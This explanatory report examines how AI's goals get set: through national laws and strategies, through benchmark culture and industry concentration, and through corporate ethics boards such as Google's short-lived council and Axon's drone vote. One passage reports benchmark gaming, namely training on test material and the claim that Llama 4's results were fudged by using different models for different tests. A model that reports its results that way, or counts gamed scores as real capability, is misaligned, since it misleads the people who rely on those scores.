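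China regulates AI through a series of narrower rules, many of which concern what the public sees. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. As in Europe, the rules leave out systems that a developer doesn't offer to the public.

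In December 2025, China's internet regulator went further with draft rules that would bar developers from designing AI companions with the goal of replacing human relationships, controlling users psychologically or encouraging addiction. Most AI law concerns what a product does, whereas this draft addressed what its developers want it to achieve. The regulator also controls political speech, so its interest in the goals of AI doesn't mean the public has any say in them.

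### What the strategies say AI is for

National strategies start from the opposite end, with what the country wants. The table gives the stated purposes of five of them.

| Strategy | What AI is for | Money or target |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Economic and military leadership, "human flourishing" | More than 90 actions, no overall budget |
| US Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Faster scientific discovery | Double the productivity of American research within a decade |
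| China's AI Plus (August 2025) | Science, industry, consumption, welfare, government, global cooperation | AI agents and devices in use across 70 percent of the economy and society by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 |
| EU AI Continent Action Plan (April 2025) | Competitiveness, technological independence | €200 billion of public and private money, including €20 billion for up to five very large computing centres |
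| Singapore's national strategy | Wider use in finance, health care, logistics and public services | 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028 |

The full title of the American plan begins with "Winning the Race". GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure* describes the plan as a roadmap to "dismantle regulatory barriers" and build up American capabilities. The plan also says AI should complement Americans' work and not replace it, which is close to what Acemoglu and his co-authors want. But its measures toward that goal are mostly training, labour market research and help for people who lose their jobs. Nothing in the plan makes a tool that complements workers more profitable than one that replaces them.

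The Genesis Mission is more specific about what to build. Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, and to pick national problems for it to work on in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. The government decided what kind of AI it wanted and put its own laboratories to work on it. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, still opens by placing the country "in a race for global technology dominance".

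China's plan sets the most measurable targets, but they measure how widely people use AI, not whether they benefit from it. The plan also tells officials to assess the risk to employment and to steer innovation resources towards areas likely to create jobs. No other strategy in the table comes so close to the economists' idea of directed technical change. The plan doesn't explain how officials should do this while also getting AI into 90 percent of the economy, a target employers could easily reach by automating.

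The EU's plan is mainly about computing capacity. The Commission wanted each of the large centres to have around 100,000 advanced chips, and aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It argued that Europe needs its own computing power to train very large models. Spending on this scale favours such models over smaller systems that need far less equipment, and it is the sort of commitment that Collingridge warned is expensive to reverse. The officials who planned the centres presented them as a way to catch up, so they had little reason to ask whether Europe should take a different path.

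### Winning a race

The aim of winning a race clearly answers only one of the four questions. A country that wants to stay ahead should go as fast as it can. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump wrote that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win (Federal Register, 2025). He used this national strategy to attack state laws, in particular a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results.

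In 2026, the argument over speed delayed a US order on vetting AI models that are unusually good at finding security flaws. Officials drafted the order after Anthropic announced such a model in April. Trump cancelled the signing on May 21 because he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). On June 2 he signed a version published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

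The order sets up the following process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. Its director decides which ones are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
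3. The developer and the government together choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. It was still a change of course for Trump, who had repealed his predecessor's AI rules within hours of taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the one he rescinded. A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute supported the voluntary approach but worried that the NSA's director would have too much discretion and could use it against companies in dispute with the government.

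The 30-day limit shows how the race affects decisions about safety. Prabhakar and colleagues report that in mid-2026 independent assessments put the best Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. A review that delayed a release by a full month would use up between an eighth and a third of that lead, though a developer can avoid some of the delay by running its own tests during the review. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lead is what allows a team to be careful. Trump treated the lead as a reason to avoid even a voluntary review, and so gave up some of the caution it allowed.

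The US government's strategy for winning the AI race with China leaves companies to decide what to build. The June order tells officials to find out whether existing grants could pay for AI that detects security flaws, which is a small decision about what to build. The Action Plan addresses how language models should talk, saying the government should buy them only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias". Neither measure determines the industry's main products. The strategy gives the government no reason to prefer an American company that concentrates on medical research over one that concentrates on replacing office staff, as long as both stay ahead of China.

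Officials who see AI development as a race have a serious argument. An authoritarian government with far better AI than everyone else might use it to dominate other countries, and then nobody else would have much say in the direction of AI. This argument supports keeping up in military technology and cyber defence, but it is a much weaker reason to speed up work on companion chatbots or advertising, which their national strategies also free from regulation.

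### Calling AI "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation the order mentions is a poll of his social media followers, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super" over "superior" intelligence.

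The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls AI, so the legal meaning did not change. The term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, including a program that estimates tomorrow's demand for electricity. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

The new name is a change of frame in Entman's terms, because it makes the promise of the technology more prominent than its problems. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House on the "limitless opportunities" the name should convey. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, which is a more specific and more worrying idea. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence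 in that sense. If the word covers every forecasting program, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds absurd, and people who want to debate whether to build AI that surpasses humans need another name for it.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model that was close to deserving it.

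### Should regulators choose technologies?

A strong criticism of risk-based law is that it takes the direction of technology as given. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued that regulators who take this approach try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom consider that people might be better off not using it. The AI Act fits her description in one respect, because one of its stated aims is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI.

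Kleck (2024), in *Democratic AI Demands Good Policy and Ethical Development*, makes the related complaint that a lack of regulation in the United States leaves ethical questions to private developers and users. Kleck, an entrepreneur and academic dean, wants societies to shape how people develop AI as well as govern the result. His remedy is to teach engineers ethics, and his own institution was about to sell such a course. Training might help an engineer notice a bad goal, but it wouldn't give anyone below the top of a company the power to change it.

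Defenders of risk-based law reply that regulators have no mandate to choose technologies. The AI Act rests on the EU's power to make the single market work, which lets it set common conditions for selling a product but would be a poor basis for deciding that Europe needs more medical AI and fewer chatbots. A regulator who tried to make such choices would also lack much of the relevant knowledge, which, as Hayek argued, is scattered among many people. Companies would also lobby hard to get their technologies approved.

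They can also point out that bans and duties affect direction. Suppose a start-up expects to earn €1 million from a tool that ranks job applicants and €800,000 from one that summarises meetings. If the duties for high-risk systems cost it €300,000, the first tool is worth only €700,000 and the start-up builds the second. The law changed which tool was worth building, much as a tax would in Acemoglu's model, even though nobody in government chose meeting summaries. A complete ban has a stronger effect, since investors are unlikely to fund software that reads employees' emotions if nobody in Europe may use it at work.

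Both sides are partly right, but the argument about mandates is weaker than it seems, because governments routinely choose technologies. The Commission applies neutral rules to products while seeking billions for computing centres suited to one kind of AI, and American officials who refuse to license models decide which scientific problems their laboratories should solve. The mandate to choose belongs to people who promote industry and science, while those responsible for considering harm get involved later, when there is a product to examine.

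A government could connect what it regulates with what it promotes without asking a regulator to choose which companies or technologies to support. It could require officials drafting a national strategy to compare several ways of spending the money, including their effects on jobs and on the concentration of power, before committing to one. China's instruction to favour innovation that creates jobs is a small step in this direction. The American and European strategies also mention workers, but neither makes funding depend on how workers are affected.

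### What officials do with the texts

Laws and strategies show what governments promise, which may differ from what they do. Prabhakar and colleagues score only what policies provide on paper, and warn that their method doesn't measure enforcement or outcomes. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, counted themes in policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the passages on regulatory approach in the Chinese texts. This is a useful measure of emphasis, but it doesn't show whether a government enforces its laws.

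The effects of much of the AI Act can't be measured yet, because the high-risk duties don't apply and the bans on nudification apps and abuse material are only days old. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Even a good record of fines wouldn't show how much the law had changed, because it would omit the products that companies decided not to build. Researchers would need to compare what firms develop in Europe and elsewhere over several years, and allow for differences in capital and customers.

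The strategies are no easier to check. China's plan has no agreed formula for measuring when AI has reached 70 percent of the economy and society, so local officials have some freedom to report success. The American order on the name "super intelligence" is a rare case where anyone can see the result, because it only concerns which term agencies use. More than two months later, Giella found both the old and new terms on the websites of several federal agencies. When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names.

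## Studies of papers and benchmarks: what AI research rewards

Unlike governments and companies, researchers seldom state their aims for AI, but they choose which work to reward with publication, jobs and grants. Those rewards depend heavily on benchmark scores. A benchmark turns a vague aim, such as understanding speech, into a number, so anyone who creates a popular one helps decide what thousands of other people will try to improve.

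### How a funder's test became the field's habit

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the American military's research agency, which wanted to know what it was getting for its money. The study draws on interviews with 45 people, including officials who ran the first scored competitions, and an analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

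For decades, DARPA gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its officials often couldn't judge the work, so they watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant holders reacted. In the 1980s, companies selling AI systems based on hand-written rules failed to deliver what they promised, and the field lost much of its funding.

In 1985 the DARPA official Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition:

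1. DARPA chooses a task, such as transcribing recorded speech.
2. Each team builds a program and runs it on recordings it has not seen before.
3. The team whose program gets the most words right wins the grant.
4. All the teams share their methods, so that others can build on them.

Only two teams entered the first contest, in 1987. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, used hand-written rules. The other, from the company BBN Technologies, used a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The next year more teams competed, and the statistical method won again, by a wide margin.

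Researchers in language processing and computer vision soon adopted the method, and conferences began to hold competitions of their own. A record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine learning venues. Earlier papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a program that learned from little data could stand out. Tables that compared only accuracy largely replaced those plots.

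Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", meaning a field centred on a few organisations, one line of research and one measure of success. Deep learning trains large layered networks on data. From 2013, papers on it multiplied, while work on rival methods stayed roughly level. A researcher who needs a record score is safest making small changes to the model that holds the record. Bigger networks scored higher, and only a few companies had the data and computing power to build the biggest. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning is hard to interpret, which made it harder to judge the work by anything except its score.

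This history shows when the changes happened more clearly than why. Deep learning might have taken over under any system of evaluation because it worked better, and rival methods lost ground mainly as a share of a growing field. For the early competitions, DARPA picked tasks with military or commercial uses, so someone had decided what the research was for. As this kind of evaluation spread, researchers could adopt an existing task and its score without making that decision again.

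### The career of one score

An inherited metric is a measure of success that people adopt in this way, without deciding afresh that it measures what matters. Accuracy on ImageNet is a well-documented example. Academic researchers introduced this collection of labelled photographs in 2009 to give computer vision far more examples to learn from. By 2012 it held about 1.3 million images. The researchers could afford to label that many only because they used an online marketplace where people worked for less than the minimum wage, which some of the researchers later regretted.

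In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than any rival. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, but graphics chips made for video games let its builders expand the design from about 10,000 parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, to 60 million. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this victory as the usual explanation for the rise of deep learning, and argues that values also shape which type of model a field adopts.

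Large companies then invested in deep learning. In 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who had designed the 1989 network, to start a laboratory, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind. The ImageNet result can't have started all of this, since Google had founded a deep learning group in 2011. But it was public evidence that bigger networks did better, and both companies already had huge stores of customer data and wanted better services and advertising. Moritz Hardt, who writes about benchmarks for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recalls companies competing fiercely over which program could best tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer.

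Researchers, recruiters and executives all had good reasons to use ImageNet scores. Researchers wanted a hard test, recruiters wanted people who had done well on it, and executives wanted proof that the technology worked. None of them had to decide that naming objects in photographs was what society most needed from AI. Few people had examined the photographs closely. Birhane's audit of ImageNet and a similar collection called Tiny Images, in *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images.

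Hardt notes that chief executives tell shareholders how their company's language models score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and that news of a small developer beating larger ones on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets around the world. SWE-Bench has been an influential test of programming. OpenAI stopped using one version of it and published evidence that leading models had been trained on some of its material. The company then reported GPT-5.3-Codex's results on a different version, SWE-Bench Pro. A developer can notice that a benchmark has stopped working and replace it with a better measure of the same ability without asking whether that ability is still the right one to pursue.

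### What researchers give as their reasons

Researchers' motives are hard to observe, but we can count the reasons they give in their papers. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these reflect and shape what the field admires.

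Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper sentence by sentence. They started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights, so as not to overlook them, and added a value whenever a sentence praised something not yet on the list, ending with 59 values. Two people coded each of 40 papers. They agreed 87 percent of the time when coding sentences, but only moderately on which values a whole paper expressed (0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

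Performance came first, in 96 percent of the papers. Generalization, efficiency, quantitative evidence and building on past work each appeared in between 84 and 89 percent, and novelty in 77 percent. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most didn't connect the work to anything society needs:

| How the paper treats societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention one | 68% |
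| Mentions one without explaining the connection | 17% |
| Partly explains the connection | 11% |
| Explains it rigorously | 4% |

Ninety-eight of the papers made no reference to possible harm. One mentioned it in passing and one discussed it.

These figures come from the final conference version. Earlier versions differ. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) quotes the 2021 preprint's figure of 87 percent for performance, and Birhane's thesis lists 67 values.

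A value that sounds public-spirited, such as efficiency, can have a narrow meaning in AI research. Of the papers that praised efficiency, only 15 percent valued needing few resources. Many offered evidence that efficiency made it possible to train larger models or use more data, but none showed that it could help people with little equipment, such as staff at a hospital with one old computer. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field defines its main values in ways that favour those who are already powerful.

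The count is good evidence of what authors think reviewers want to read, but weaker evidence of what the authors themselves care about. A proof that an algorithm finishes sooner has no natural place for a discussion of justice, and neither would many physics papers. The sample also ends in 2019, before chatbots made AI's effects a subject of everyday argument. But it includes papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video, and their authors' failure to mention surveillance or deepfakes is much harder to excuse.

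Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) studied a far larger set of papers in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used lists of telltale words to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Those in operating systems and computer architecture stressed efficiency and performance, so AI isn't the only field that values measurable results. Interdisciplinary work, such as computational biology, more often mentioned openness.

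Birhane and colleagues had warned against this method because a word search finds values expressed in stock phrases and misses subtler ones. It easily finds "outperforms" but can miss concern for the people who will live with a system, which can be worded in many ways. Abstracts also leave little room for doubts. The larger study therefore supports the finding that performance and novelty lead, but provides little evidence about how often researchers think about harm.

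### Industry's share of research

The share of famous papers with an author from a company also rose, from 24 percent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 percent ten years later. When Birhane and colleagues counted funding as well as authorship, 79 percent of the later papers had ties to a company and 81 percent had ties to a university. They also report that the largest technology companies' share rose from 21 to 66 percent, but they describe this in one place as a share of all the papers and in another as a share of the corporate ties.

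Universities are much more visible in research papers than among the makers of notable models, more than nine tenths of which came from industry in 2025. But academics often depend on companies for grants, data and computing power. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A former research director at the Chinese company Baidu told them that NIST, the American standards agency that helped run early AI competitions, "no longer matters".

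### Who writes the tests

Since benchmarks guide so much of this work, it matters who makes them. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, used a public registry of language model benchmarks to estimate how much influence each institution has. They began by giving every benchmark a score:

a = log(1 + c) + 0.25 × log(1 + s)

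Here c is the number of times other papers cite the benchmark, and s is its number of GitHub stars. Each institution behind the benchmark gets an equal share of its score, and an institution's authority is the sum of its shares.

A benchmark with 999 citations and 9,999 stars scores about 9.2 (using natural logarithms), so three institutions that made it together would receive 3.1 each. One with 99 citations and no stars scores 4.6, half as much, though it is far less popular. Because the logarithm shrinks large numbers, an institution gains much more authority by helping to make many benchmarks than by making one famous one.

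In the study's data, one institution held 31 percent of all authority, and the top three of the 424 institutions held nearly half. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to almost 1 when one holder has everything, was 0.89. It would have the same value if 11 percent of the institutions shared all the authority equally and the rest had none. Model development was less concentrated, and the most productive developer made about 17 percent of the models in the data. In a separate ranking by connections between benchmarks, authors and institutions, Google came first, followed by Microsoft and Stanford University.

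These numbers are rough. For each author, the researchers gave a language model the paper's title and year and asked it to name the person's main institution at the time. The model's wrong guesses may favor famous institutions, which would exaggerate the concentration. The paper's figures also conflict. It gives the same Gini coefficient, 0.889, for countries and institutions, but a table of checks starts from 0.675. Another index of concentration in the paper is too low for any institution to hold more than about 20 percent. The finding that a few institutions have much more influence than the rest is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little confidence.

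Cebrian and colleagues see some benefit in concentration, because researchers need some common tests to compare their work. But an institution that maintains a popular test can decide which tasks to add and what counts as failure. Of the 134 benchmarks that met the study's conditions for openness, 13 tested for bias and four for toxic language. Cebrian and colleagues also simulated a field in which people usually choose whichever test is already popular. A small but continuing supply of new tests was enough to stop one from dominating, while discouraging the use of stale tests made little difference. In reality, researchers have published many new benchmarks since 2021 without a statistically clear fall in concentration.

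### Power over the scoreboard

Recent critics draw political conclusions from this. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarking can be a form of injustice even when almost everyone involved means well. They use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, and say that four of its forms apply:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to improve a score, and the companies that can turn the improvements into products collect most of the benefit.
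- **Marginalisation:** researchers who lack computing power, or who study neglected languages, struggle to get attention.
- **Powerlessness:** skilled people compete under rules that they have little chance of changing.
- **Cultural imperialism:** a test built around one culture's knowledge passes for a neutral measure.

Suppose a test has 95 questions in English and five in Swahili. A developer that raises its English accuracy from 80 to 84 percent gains 3.8 points overall. Raising its Swahili accuracy from 20 to 80 percent would make the product far more useful to Swahili speakers but add only 3 points. The developer therefore has an incentive to put English first, even if everyone at the company cares about Swahili speakers.

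Branford and Kraft also describe companies bending the rules. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In December 2024, OpenAI used a FrontierMath score to advertise its o3 model, and the public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems had been verbal. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025. LeCun, who was no longer Meta's chief AI scientist when he spoke, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

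These cases concern honest measurement, and better rules could prevent them without changing what anyone is trying to build. Better rules could also address the problem in a review that Branford and Kraft cite, which covered 445 language model benchmarks and found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Branford and Kraft's argument about who chooses the field's goals depends more on interpretation. "Oppression" is a strong word for the position of a well-paid researcher who has to chase a score, though it fits poorly paid data labelers more easily. Their most useful distinction is between injustices that nobody could stop alone and those that powerful actors could avoid. No company created the competition over benchmarks by itself, but the leading ones could change which results they advertise.

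Good tests are also scarce for an economic reason. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a published score as a system's true quality plus bias and noise, with the noise growing as the test becomes less valid. A question separates two models best when its difficulty is close to what they can do. If every leading model can answer the same 90 of 100 questions, only the other ten can show which is better, and writing more questions that are hard enough takes experts, who are scarce. FrontierMath has become less useful in this way. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94 percent on it by September.

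Suppose a better test would cost $30 million to build and be worth $100 million to everyone who relies on it, but its maker could collect only $20 million of that. The maker would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't build the test. A large AI company might pay for it anyway, because influence over the test would also give it influence over how the public sees AI progress. Esposito and Zhang recommend publicly funded, independently managed tests with secret questions and open procedures. This would make the scores more trustworthy, but someone would still have to choose which abilities to test.

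In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes changing what reviewers reward. A researcher would state an idea about how models work, say what pattern it predicts, and design the simplest experiment that could reveal that pattern. A group with modest equipment could publish good work without beating Google's score. A wider range of people could contribute, though mainly to the scientific understanding of models, and companies could still build whatever they liked.

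### AGI as the field's north star

Individual benchmarks measure narrow skills, but many researchers and companies see them as steps towards AGI. Acemoglu and his co-authors object to that goal because of what it does to workers. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that it makes the field worse at choosing goals at all. They describe six traps:

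| Trap | What goes wrong | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People use one word for different goals | Media and marketing refer to AGI as if everyone agreed what it was |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" without checking that it resembles the human faculty |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | A political or ethical choice passes for a technical one | Definitions of intelligence leave out why some abilities count as desirable |
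| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that its merits don't justify | Researchers chase record scores for money and reputation |
| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions | Papers praise "generality" without defining it |
| Normalized Exclusion | People affected by AI, and experts in other fields, have no say in its goals | Few groups outside large companies can afford the computing power |

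An engineer, an investor and a voter could all support "building AGI" while wanting different things. OpenAI is an example of this illusion of consensus. It has published two definitions of AGI, and press reports cited in the paper describe a third, in an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals. They also recommend pursuing many goals by many routes, and spreading computing power more evenly among them. Finally, they recommend that users, people affected by AI, data workers and people from other disciplines help choose the goals.

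The paper also answers the objection that AGI only needs a better definition. It admits that it can't rule this out, but argues that people usually want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. This suggestion is the weakest part of the paper because it doesn't meet the paper's own demand for specific goals. "Benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already promises in its mission to benefit all of humanity.

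Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more convincing when they question attempts to change the field's course with another benchmark. François Chollet designed the ARC tests partly to encourage new approaches, but they doubted that this would outweigh the extra competition for records. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The test may have prompted new methods inside OpenAI, but it didn't move the lead to a different kind of developer.

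The paper is also a partial counterexample to the claim that nobody considers the direction of AI as a whole. Its 16 authors ask what the field should build and for whom, and they propose a different way of deciding. But they can influence the field only through argument and peer review, which give them no control over the computing power they want to redistribute.

### What benchmarks got right

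Hardt agrees with critics that benchmarks narrow research, encourage cheating, repeat social biases and give large companies an advantage. "All of this is true," he writes, but he argues that competition over benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances, and that anyone who accepts that the progress is real has to accept that benchmarks in some sense worked.

Benchmarks worked partly because they let strangers compare results without trusting each other. A model's score on one set of photographs predicts little about its score on another, but the ranking of models tends to stay the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of messy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. A team that chose the best design for ImageNet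 had therefore usually chosen a good one for other images too.

A shared test can also protect outsiders. Before 1987, a speech researcher with an unfashionable idea had to persuade a small circle of grant holders, many of whom preferred theories of language. With a shared test, BBN's statistical program only had to get more words right. The critics' concern about exclusion therefore applies to the older system too, perhaps more strongly. Today, however, a clever idea may need an enormous amount of computing power before it achieves a leading score.

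Hardt also thinks the old arrangement is in trouble. Models now learn from much of the internet, so one may rank higher because its training data prepared it for the test. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, which gives A the better average rank. Two weak models are then added, and they come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

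### Whether success settles the choice of goals

The best evidence for the field's chosen route now comes from mathematics. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its general-purpose model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the pseudonymous writer djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

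These results refute some of the criticisms. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved, so its ability isn't only a product of leaked test questions. General-purpose models have also gone much further than several of Koch and Peterson's interviewees expected. Those interviewees thought that adding data and computing power would bring ever smaller gains, and that the field would have to look elsewhere. Branford and Kraft's advice to be sceptical of claims about human-like reasoning also looks dated, at least for mathematics.

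The success is less direct evidence of whether the field chose the right goals. Mathematics suits this kind of research unusually well because a computer can check a proof, much as it can score a benchmark. Koch and Peterson make a similar point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had already turned the problem into a competition with a clear measure of success, and one of them said that "science is almost never this way". A computer cannot check whether a companion chatbot has been good for a lonely person after five years, or whether a town is better off after its largest employer automates.

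Defenders of the general-purpose route answer the charge of generality debt by arguing that a model that can do almost anything doesn't commit society to one use, so developers can build the ability first and let users choose the goals later. For example, companies that were mainly trying to sell office software also gave many people a theorem prover they had never wanted. This is the strongest answer to the charge, because postponing the decision produced something valuable that a planner might not have thought to ask for.

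But users can choose only among the uses that developers support and that they can afford, and developers have already spent money and talent on general models that could have gone elsewhere. Nobody knows what the rival methods of the 2000s, or a large programme of specialised medical tools, would have achieved with the same resources. Even if a company can use one model both to prove theorems and to replace an accounts department, it still has to divide its computing power between the two tasks, and no benchmark compares their value.

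## Case histories of ethics bodies: what they were allowed to decide

An ethics body is a board, committee or team that judges AI work on ethical grounds, inside or outside the organisation that does the work. Its members can ask questions that can't be answered with a benchmark score, such as whether anyone should build a system at all. Their influence depends on what the organisation lets them decide.

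### Advice, review and veto

Most ethics bodies can only advise managers, who then decide what to do. Others review single projects. Sony's AI ethics committee, for example, reads a team's proposal and sends back feedback and guidance, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for governing AI. A few bodies can veto what managers want to do.

| Power | Example | What its members can do |
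|---|---|---|
| Advice | Google's advisory council, Axon's ethics board | Give an opinion that managers may ignore |
| Review of single projects | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Ask for changes before a project gets its money |
| Veto | OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Halt the release of a model |
| Veto | Meta's Oversight Board | Decide whether particular posts stay on Facebook or Instagram |

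A company that sets up an ethics body has to choose the body's duties, legal form and members, and how binding its decisions will be. The duties can include interpreting the company's principles, overseeing releases and advising on research priorities. They can also include electing company directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.

An ethics committee of employees hears about plans early, but managers can dismiss its members. A legally separate organisation is harder to silence, but it depends on the company for information and often for money. Meta reduces its Oversight Board's financial dependence by funding it several years in advance through a trust.

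The power to make binding decisions is the hardest for a company to give its ethics board. If the company breaks a contract with the board, it will probably have to pay compensation, but a court may not force it to comply. A board can more easily enforce rights attached to a special class of shares, like the one Anthropic's trust holds.

### Nine days at Google

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including a privacy researcher, a former American diplomat and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, said the council would review the company's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019).

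Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) gave the council only an advisory role. It said members would meet four times that year to consider difficult subjects such as facial recognition and offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Google said it would publish a summary of their discussions, but it did not promise to follow their advice.

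One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A group of Google employees campaigned publicly against her membership, as The Star's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported. Google ended the council on April 4, saying it "can't function as we wanted". Its first meeting was due that month.

The council never gave Google any advice to reject, so its failure is weak evidence about whether advisory boards can influence products. It does show how much depends on the first appointments. Google chose the members, and its staff brought down the council by objecting to one of them. Employees had also protested the Pentagon drone contract in 2018, shortly before Google published its list of AI applications it would not pursue. In both cases, people with no formal role in judging the ethics of Google's work had more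 influence than the council.

### Axon's board and the armed drone

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, had a board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials to advise it on AI in policing. Axon paid members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board met formally only twice a year, though members were in touch with the company between meetings.

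Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use them only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

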